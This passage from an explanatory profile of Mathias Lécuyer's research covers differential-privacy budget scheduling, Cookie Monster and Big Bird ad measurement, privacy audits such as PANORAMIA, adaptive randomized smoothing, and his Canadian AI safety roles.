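| C | 1.5, 1 | 2, 2 | A runs, C waits | 1.5, 0.5 |

B overtakes A because B's largest request is 1 and A's is 1.5. When C arrives, it ties with A at 1.5, and A goes first because A's other request is smaller than C's. C then has to wait for more of Tuesday's budget.

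Luo and colleagues prove that a job runs immediately if it is among the first *N* to request each of its blocks and asks for no more than a fair share of any of them. Developers also gain nothing by exaggerating their needs, because a larger request moves a job down the list.

In a test with a single block, three quarters of the jobs requested 1% of the budget and the rest requested 10%. Serving jobs in order of arrival allowed 28 to run, dividing the budget evenly among waiting jobs allowed up to 38, and DPF allowed up to 100. The budget can fit 100 jobs only if each uses 1%, so DPF reached that figure by running none of the large jobs. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the large jobs are worth.

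PrivateKube can also protect larger units of data than the single events that Sage protects. A block can hold all of one user's data, or everything one user did in a day.

Two later systems get more use out of the privacy budget. *Turbo* (Kostopoulou, Tholoniat and colleagues, 2023) reuses the answers to past database queries to answer new ones, and conserves 1.7 to 15.9 times more budget than simpler ways of storing answers. *DPack* (Tholoniat, Kostopoulou and colleagues, 2022) aims to run as many jobs as possible rather than to share the budget fairly. It runs 1.3 to 1.7 times as many jobs as DPF on a workload modelled on Alibaba's, but serves only 60% of the jobs that request no more than a fair share, compared with DPF's 90%.

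### DP-AdamBC

A team can also train a better model with the privacy budget it has. *DP-AdamBC* (2023) corrects a problem that arises when Adam, a popular training algorithm, runs with differential privacy. For each model parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the parameter, and another of the squared gradient, called the second moment. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so parameters with small but steady gradients still change by a useful amount.

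Private training adds random noise to the gradients. The noise is as often positive as negative, so it tends to cancel out in the first average, but its square is never negative and inflates the second. Suppose two parameters have steady gradients of 0.01 and 0.001, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Without noise, their second moments would be 0.0001 and 0.000001. With noise, they become about 0.0101 and 0.0100, so Adam divides both gradients by about 0.1. Adam's adjustment is lost, and the first parameter moves ten times as far as the second, as it would under plain gradient descent.

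DP-AdamBC subtracts the variance of the noise, here 0.01, which restores the two original values on average. The people training the model chose the noise, so they know its variance exactly. The correction doesn't use the data again, so the privacy guarantee stays the same. In any one step, the estimate is still noisy and the subtraction can leave a value near or below zero, so DP-AdamBC also changes the small constant that keeps Adam from dividing by zero.

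### Cookie Monster

In the systems described so far, one company holds the data and keeps track of the budget. Lécuyer and his Columbia colleagues next applied privacy budgets to web advertising, where the data are on millions of people's devices. Advertisers want to know how many people who saw an ad went on to buy the product. They have traditionally measured this by tracking people across websites with third-party cookies, which Safari and Firefox now block. Google, Apple, Meta and Mozilla each worked on replacements that would reveal only noisy totals.

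In *Cookie Monster*, Tholoniat, Kostopoulou and colleagues (2024) compared these designs and developed a way to manage their privacy budgets that uses them up more slowly. Meta and Mozilla's first proposal, IPA, kept one central budget per advertiser, and every query used up some of it for every user. In Google's and Apple's designs, each device keeps its own budget. Cookie Monster does the same, with a separate budget for each advertiser and each period, such as a week.

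Suppose someone sees a shop's shoe ad in week 1 and again in week 2, then buys a $70 pair in week 4. The shop's website asks the browser for a report on ads from the past four weeks and states the ε it will use. The browser checks each week separately:

- In week 1, the shop's budget has already run out, so the browser ignores that ad.
- In week 2, it finds an ad and enough budget. The shop's most expensive shoes cost $100, so the noise in the final total will be large enough to hide a $100 purchase. This purchase can change the total by only $70, so the browser deducts 0.7ε instead of ε.
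- In weeks 3 and 4, there are no ads for the shoes, so it deducts nothing.

The browser credits the $70 to the week 2 ad and sends the shop an encrypted report that the shop can't read. The shop collects reports from many buyers and passes them to an aggregation service, which adds them up and returns only the total, with noise added. The service runs either on secure hardware or on several servers that compute the total together, none of which can read an individual report.

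The deductions are smaller than under ordinary differential privacy because they depend on what is on the device. Tholoniat and colleagues prove that this method gives each device's data for each period the protection set by its own budget, a guarantee known as individual differential privacy.

They tested the design on a synthetic dataset of 24 million purchases from a large advertiser that ran 80 queries. A system modelled on IPA completed only three of the 80 queries before its budget ran out. Cookie Monster and a system modelled on Google's design both completed all 80, but Cookie Monster's average budget use was up to 206 times lower.

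Those savings depend on most people having seen few relevant ads. In this dataset, ads accounted for only 1% of purchases. The researchers also tested Cookie Monster on real data from the ad company Criteo, adding synthetic ads to make up for missing records. With nine extra ads per purchase, it used nearly as much budget as the Google-style system.

The other weakness is bias. When a device has no budget left, it sends an empty report, because sending none would reveal something about its owner's history. The empty report looks the same as one from a buyer who never saw the ad, so the advertiser underestimates how well the ad worked and can't tell by how much. Google's design has the same problem.

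Cookie Monster can attach a second, private count of how many reports may be affected. Under a deliberately heavy load, discarding queries with an estimated error above 5% reduced the largest true error from 21% to 4%. But this left only 30% of the queries, and the discarded ones still used up privacy budget. The prototype took 9 milliseconds to produce a report when it found 10 ads and 57 milliseconds when it found 100. A website could time the response to learn something about what a user had seen, and the researchers left fixing this leak for future work.

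### Big Bird and the web standard

Cookie Monster's method became the basis for the Attribution API, a planned standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). The researchers then showed in *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) that the method's privacy guarantee, which treats each advertiser separately, did not hold in practice. For example, a shoe shop's measurements may lead it to bid more for ads on a news site. The ads that people then see become part of the data that a hat shop measures, so the hat shop's results can reveal more than its budget should allow. In the worst case, the excess grows in proportion to the number of advertisers, even if none share results. Cookie Monster's proof did not cover this effect because it assumed that the data was fixed.

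The remedy is a budget on each device that all websites share, but an attacker can sabotage it. The attacker can register many web domains cheaply and, when somebody visits one, redirect the browser through the rest. Each domain records an ad for another to measure and requests a report, using up its own allowance. If the shared budget is 8 and each domain may use 1, eight domains can empty it in a single visit. Honest shops then get empty reports from that device until the next period.

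Big Bird prevents this with quotas based on how real advertising works. A real measurement uses budget only when someone sees an ad on one site and later buys something on another. Big Bird therefore limits how much of the shared budget can go to ads from any one site, and how much any one site can use by reporting purchases. It also limits the number of sites, usually to two or three, that can become active through a single user action, such as a click. With a shared budget of 8, a limit of 1 per purchase site and two sites per action, an attacker needs at least eight purchase sites and four actions by the same person to use up the budget. The attacker therefore has to attract real visitors as well as register domains.

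The researchers simulated an attacker with 25 domains and the traffic of the ten busiest sites in a Criteo dataset. Without an attack, advertisers' measurements had a median error of 5.2%. The attack raised this to 48.5% with a shared budget and no quotas, but only to 5.5% with Big Bird. An attacker who somehow knew the remaining quotas on every device could still push the error to 28.6%. Allowing only one site per action reduced that to 10%, but would interfere with ordinary redirects, such as those from shortened links. Big Bird also doesn't stop attackers from faking purchases, or protect a site that does business with a malicious partner.

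The tests used a loose privacy limit, a shared budget of ε = 8 per device per day, which allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of almost 3,000. Kostopoulou and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, had noted in the Turbo paper that many consider values of ε above 1 meaningless. Most devices should use much less than this budget, since only relevant ads draw on it, but the system guarantees only that they will not exceed it.

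The W3C draft now uses Big Bird's algorithm and includes a section on the weakness of separate budgets. The editors had considered the sabotage problem serious enough to hold up the standard. Two of them, Benjamin Case of Meta and Martin Thomson of Mozilla, also co-wrote the Big Bird paper, so its adoption is not an independent endorsement, although the changes went through the W3C's public process. All the major browser makers are taking part. In August 2026 the draft was in wide review, a step toward becoming a Candidate Recommendation, which is a later stage of W3C approval.

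## From 2024: privacy audits, adaptive defences and national AI safety roles

In 2024, Lécuyer and his students published a privacy audit for people who have no control over a model's training. Privacy budgets protect people only if companies choose to use them, but an audit can measure how much a model reveals about its training data even if its developers didn't use one.

Audits rely on membership inference. Suppose a coin flip decides whether each of many records goes into the training data, and an auditor then guesses from the model's behaviour which records were included. If the training is differentially private with δ = 0, the expected share of correct guesses is at most e<sup>ε</sup>/(1 + e<sup>ε</sup>), or 73% at ε = 1. An auditor who is right 90% of the time has shown that ε is at least about 2.2, minus a margin for chance.

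Early audits retrained the model many times. In 2023, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski reduced this to a single training run, but the auditor still had to choose at random which records to leave out of training. A hospital that contributed patient records to a shared model can't make that choice, especially after the model is trained.

### PANORAMIA

In *PANORAMIA* (2024), Kazmi, Lautraite and colleagues used synthetic records in place of records left out of training. The auditor needs to know only some of the training data, such as the hospital's own records, and trains a generator on part of it to produce the synthetic records. The auditor then trains two classifiers to tell the remaining real records from synthetic ones. The baseline classifier receives only the record. The second also receives the audited model's loss on the record, which measures how badly the model predicts it.

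Both classifiers can use flaws in the synthetic records, such as an oddly drawn face, but only the second can also use what the audited model has memorised. The difference in their performance therefore measures the leakage.

To measure this, Kazmi and colleagues call a generator *c*-close if it produces every possible record with at least e<sup>−*c*</sup> times the record's real probability. When the baseline guesses that a record is real, it can be right at most e<sup>*c*</sup>/(1 + e<sup>*c*</sup>) of the time on average. For the second classifier, *c* + ε replaces *c* in this limit. In one test on CIFAR-10 images, the baseline's results implied that *c* was at least 2.44, or being right 92% of the time. The second classifier's results implied that *c* + ε was at least 3.60, or 97.3%. PANORAMIA reports the difference, 1.16, as the leakage.

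This is not a strict lower bound on ε, because 2.44 is itself only a lower bound on *c*. A better baseline might detect flaws in the synthetic images that this one missed. If *c* were really 3.2, an ε of 0.4 would explain the second classifier's success. Kazmi and colleagues call this a major limitation. They strengthened the baseline by giving it the loss of a separate model trained on synthetic images, which raised the estimate of *c* from 1.25 to 2.44. With the weaker baseline, the same audit would have given a leakage of 2.35 instead of 1.16.

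They compared the results with those of the single-run audit, which used real left-out records. Models that train for many epochs, or passes through the training data, tend to memorise more.

| Data | Audited model | Epochs | PANORAMIA | Single-run audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photos | ResNet-101 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 photos | ResNet-101 | 100 | 1.16 | 1.41 |
| CelebA faces | small image network | 100 | 1.33 | 1.46 |
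| WikiText articles | GPT-2 | 37 | 0.22 | 2.82 |
| WikiText articles | GPT-2 | 150 | 2.40 | 5.73 |
| Adult (census table) | small network | 100 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

PANORAMIA nearly matched the single-run audit on images but missed more than half of the leakage that audit found in GPT-2, a small language model. The figures of 0.22 and 0.06 are within the margin of error of zero. The census table contains a few extreme values, such as very large capital gains, that the generator rarely reproduced, so the baseline could identify those people's records as real without information from the audited model. This is a weakness because unusual records normally make an audit easier.

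PANORAMIA has one advantage in accuracy because it can test every training record the auditor knows, while the single-run audit is limited by the number of records the developers left out of training. With more data, PANORAMIA measured leakage of 2.62 in the ResNet-101 trained for 100 epochs, compared with 2.23 for the single-run audit.

Lécuyer's profile at the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) describes this as a way to audit models "given only API access", meaning that the auditor can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. The auditor needs no other access to the model, but does need some of the training data and outputs detailed enough to compute the loss.

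### Later audits without retraining

In *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026), Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues tried to reuse PANORAMIA's synthetic CIFAR-10 images. Their classifiers, which had no access to the audited model, ranked a real image above a synthetic one in 91.5 to 97.5% of random pairs. The real and synthetic images were too different to yield a meaningful lower bound, so the researchers built a better image generator. The finding shows that PANORAMIA depends heavily on its baseline, which is meant to correct for such differences.

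Their own method estimates, from each record alone, how likely it is to be a training record. The easier a record is to recognise this way, the less a correct guess about it counts. The result is a valid lower bound as long as the estimates don't understate how recognisable the records are. Nobody can prove that this condition holds, but a sceptic can try to refute it by building a better classifier.

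Cebere and colleagues also repeated PANORAMIA's GPT-2 experiment. After 150 epochs, the lower bound was 1.86 without correction and between 0.67 and 0.76 with it, depending on how they made the estimates. These figures use a different privacy measure from the ε values in the table, so the two can't be compared.

Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, audit models without a trained generator. Web text contains many random strings, such as the hashes that identify versions of a file. For each one in the training data, an auditor can generate 31 new strings of the same kind and check which of the 32 the model assigns the highest probability. Any of them could equally well have been the original, so the real one should come first more often than chance only if the model has memorised it. Under differential privacy with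 δ = 0, the real string comes first with probability at most e<sup>ε</sup>/(31 + e<sup>ε</sup>), which is 3% at ε = 0 and 83% at ε = 5.

This gives a true lower bound and takes less computation than training a generator. But it measures how well a model memorizes random strings, which may differ from how well it memorizes a medical note. It also doesn't help a hospital whose data are images. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) is narrower in another way, since it tests only whether a model reveals the labels of its training records.

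### Adaptive Randomized Smoothing

Lécuyer returned to certified robustness in 2024 with *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, written with Saiyue Lyu, Shadab Shaikh and Frederick Shpilevskiy at UBC and Evan Shelhamer at Google DeepMind. PixelDP and the certificate from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter add equally strong noise to every part of an image, including parts irrelevant to its classification. The new method instead makes two noisy passes over each image. The first picks out the relevant area, and the second classifies the image using mainly that area.

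Several researchers had already tried to adapt smoothing to each image, but some of their certificates were invalid. If the noise depends on the image, an attacker who alters the image can also alter the noise, so the proof has to allow for that.

Differential privacy already has rules for computations in which later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Lyu and colleagues used *f*-DP, a newer form of differential privacy that replaces ε and δ with a curve. For each rate of false alarms, the curve gives the lowest rate at which someone trying to tell two inputs apart can miss a real difference. Using *f*-DP, they obtained exactly the same certificate as Cohen and colleagues and could still combine several steps.

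If the two looks use Gaussian noise with standard deviations σ<sub>1</sub> and σ<sub>2</sub>, together they give the same certificate as one look with noise σ, where

1/σ² = 1/σ<sub>1</sub>² + 1/σ<sub>2</sub>².

To match a single look with σ = 1, two equally noisy looks each need σ of about 1.41, because their values of 1/σ² (1/2 each) must add up to 1. Averaging the two looks brings the noise back down to σ = 1. Choosing the second look on the basis of the first therefore does not weaken the certificate.

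The gain comes from the mask, a set of pixel weights between 0 and 1 that a small network computes from the first look at the image. The method is for infinity-norm attacks, which can change every pixel at once, so removing pixels also removes the changes an attacker could have made there.

If the mask removes three quarters of the image and keeps the rest unchanged, the noise needed in the second look falls from 1.41 to 0.71, because it is proportional to the square root of the number of pixels left. Combining both looks leaves noise of about 0.63 on the remaining pixels, compared with 1 under ordinary smoothing. Masking doesn't reduce the noise needed against 2-norm attacks, because the attacker could put the whole change into the pixels the mask keeps.

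Lyu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 photos pasted onto larger, irrelevant backgrounds, on CelebA portraits where the model had to tell whether the mouth was slightly open, and on ImageNet. In the table, "certified" means certified accuracy at the stated infinity-norm, and "accuracy" means ordinary accuracy.

| Test | Noise σ | Measure | Ordinary smoothing | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
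| CIFAR-10, no background | 1.0 | accuracy | 48.0% | 49.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 96 × 96 background | 1.0 | accuracy | 33.8% | 56.3% |
| CelebA | 1.0 | accuracy | 83.3% | 91.0% |
| CelebA | 0.5 | certified at 0.004 | 45.0% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | accuracy | 43.6% | 44.5% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | certified at 0.001 | 48.9% | 50.5% |

The largest gain in accuracy is on a benchmark that the researchers designed to suit their method, and even there a competing method that adjusts the shape of the noise reached 41.3%. The CelebA result is more convincing because it uses natural photos, though the answer still depends on a small part of each photo. On ImageNet, the main subject often fills much of the picture and the method helps only a little. The method also takes 26 seconds instead of 12 to certify one CIFAR-10 image.

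### The diffusion version

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues use one to clean up an image before classifying it. At each step, the model predicts what the finished image will look like, and the method nudges this prediction towards the real input. Each nudge reveals a little about the input and uses up part of a privacy budget. The nudges stop when the budget runs out, which keeps the certificate valid for 2-norm attacks.

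The researchers tested several versions on 250 ImageNet photos. At σ = 2, the best version classified 32.0% of the photos correctly with statistical confidence, before allowing for any attack. A simpler method that removes all the noise in one step reached 26.8%. But an earlier multi-step method without the nudges reached 31.2%, only two photos fewer than the best version, so the nudges may have contributed little. At σ = 1, the one-step method did slightly better than every adaptive version.

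### How far certified defences reach

Shpilevskiy and colleagues write that smoothing can still certify only against small attacks and that it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The classifier they used has an accuracy of 88.6% without noise, but in their tests no method exceeded 48% at σ = 2.

The attacks are very small. Ordinary image files store each colour value in 255 steps, so an infinity-norm of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest change a file can record. At 0.005, slightly more than one step, Lyu and colleagues certified only 23.1% of ImageNet photos. Other researchers have proved that, for many kinds of noise, infinity-norm certificates must shrink as images get larger. The mask is meant to avoid this problem.

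Classifiers may resist attacks better than their certificates imply. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) addresses this gap with a new certificate that also accounts for how quickly the classifier's output can change near a given image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) and *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) continue the research on smoothing.

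Lécuyer's Amii profile credits him with the "first, and still dominant, scalable defense" against adversarial examples with provable guarantees. His CIFAR biography claims only that it was the first. "First" is fair, since PixelDP was the first defence to certify robustness on ImageNet. "Dominant" is reasonable for randomized smoothing, but not for PixelDP's own certificate. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, still ranks the approach of Cohen and colleagues ahead of PixelDP's certificate. Smoothing also has competition, since other researchers have certified ImageNet classifiers without random noise.

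Both profiles add that adversarial examples can be used for jailbreaks, which get an AI model to do things its developers trained it to refuse. This is true, but readers could easily infer that the defence stops jailbreaks. PixelDP and its two adaptive successors certify that an image classifier's label won't change when pixel values change slightly. In a typical jailbreak, the attacker rewrites the prompt freely, so the changes aren't confined to a small range that a certificate could cover, and a harmful answer can take many forms. None of the three papers tests the defence on a chatbot.

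### Causal forecasting at Wiremind

Lécuyer is also head of research at Wiremind, a company that makes pricing software for transport operators. *Training and Evaluating Causal Forecasting Models for Time-Series* (2024) is about predicting how many seats a train will sell each day at a given price. An ordinary model trained on past sales can get the effect of price wrong. If a railway raises prices on busy days, for example, high prices and high sales occur together, and the model may predict that raising prices sells more seats. The paper uses orthogonal learning, which first predicts both price and sales from the other available data, then estimates the effect of price from the errors in those predictions. The researchers tested it on private rail data and a public health dataset. According to Lécuyer's Amii profile, several airlines and train companies use this work to set ticket prices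 on "billion dollars of revenue". The profile doesn't include the companies' names or how much they gained.

### Public roles and awards

In February 2025, Lécuyer joined the research council of the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme at CIFAR. The federal government had launched the institute in November 2024 with C$50 million. The council advises CIFAR on running the programme, which studies the risks of advanced AI and ways to detect and reduce them. The programme's co-directors, Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, lead its scientific work, according to Brooks (2025) in *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership*.

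He is also a member of a research network on synthetic evidence in courts, which the same programme launched in November 2025 with C$700,000 over two years. The network plans a free, open-source tool to help judges, court staff and people without lawyers spot fake images and videos, and court documents containing false information generated by a chatbot. Brooks (2025) reports in *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* that Maura Grossman, one of the network's directors, said the tool should identify when its results are uncertain. Lécuyer was not among the six members named at the launch, but CIFAR's *Safeguarding Courts from Synthetic AI Content* now lists him.

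In May 2026, CIFAR and the Canadian government appointed him a Canada CIFAR AI Chair through Amii, one of the country's three national AI institutes. He was one of 42 new and renewed chairs sharing C$24 million. The post offers flexible long-term funding, support for training students and opportunities to collaborate across the country, according to Davidson's *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent* (2026). Two other UBC computer scientists, Hila Gonen and Serena Wang, became chairs at the same time, according to UBC Computer Science's *CIFAR selects 3 UBC professors as new Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*.

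Lécuyer's awards include a Google Research Scholar award, dated 2021 in one of his two CIFAR biographies and 2022 in the other. Cookie Monster's software received an honourable mention at the SOSP conference in 2024, and he received a distinguished reviewer award from the SaTML conference on trustworthy machine learning in 2025.

Lécuyer does not appear to have made public statements about AI risk or regulation, but he writes on his website that randomized smoothing "serves as a building block for other AI safety tools". His examples are fairness guarantees, robust watermarks and "unlearnable examples", which are data altered so that models can't learn from them. In April 2025, he spoke to an AI safety reading group in Toronto about measuring robustness and privacy.
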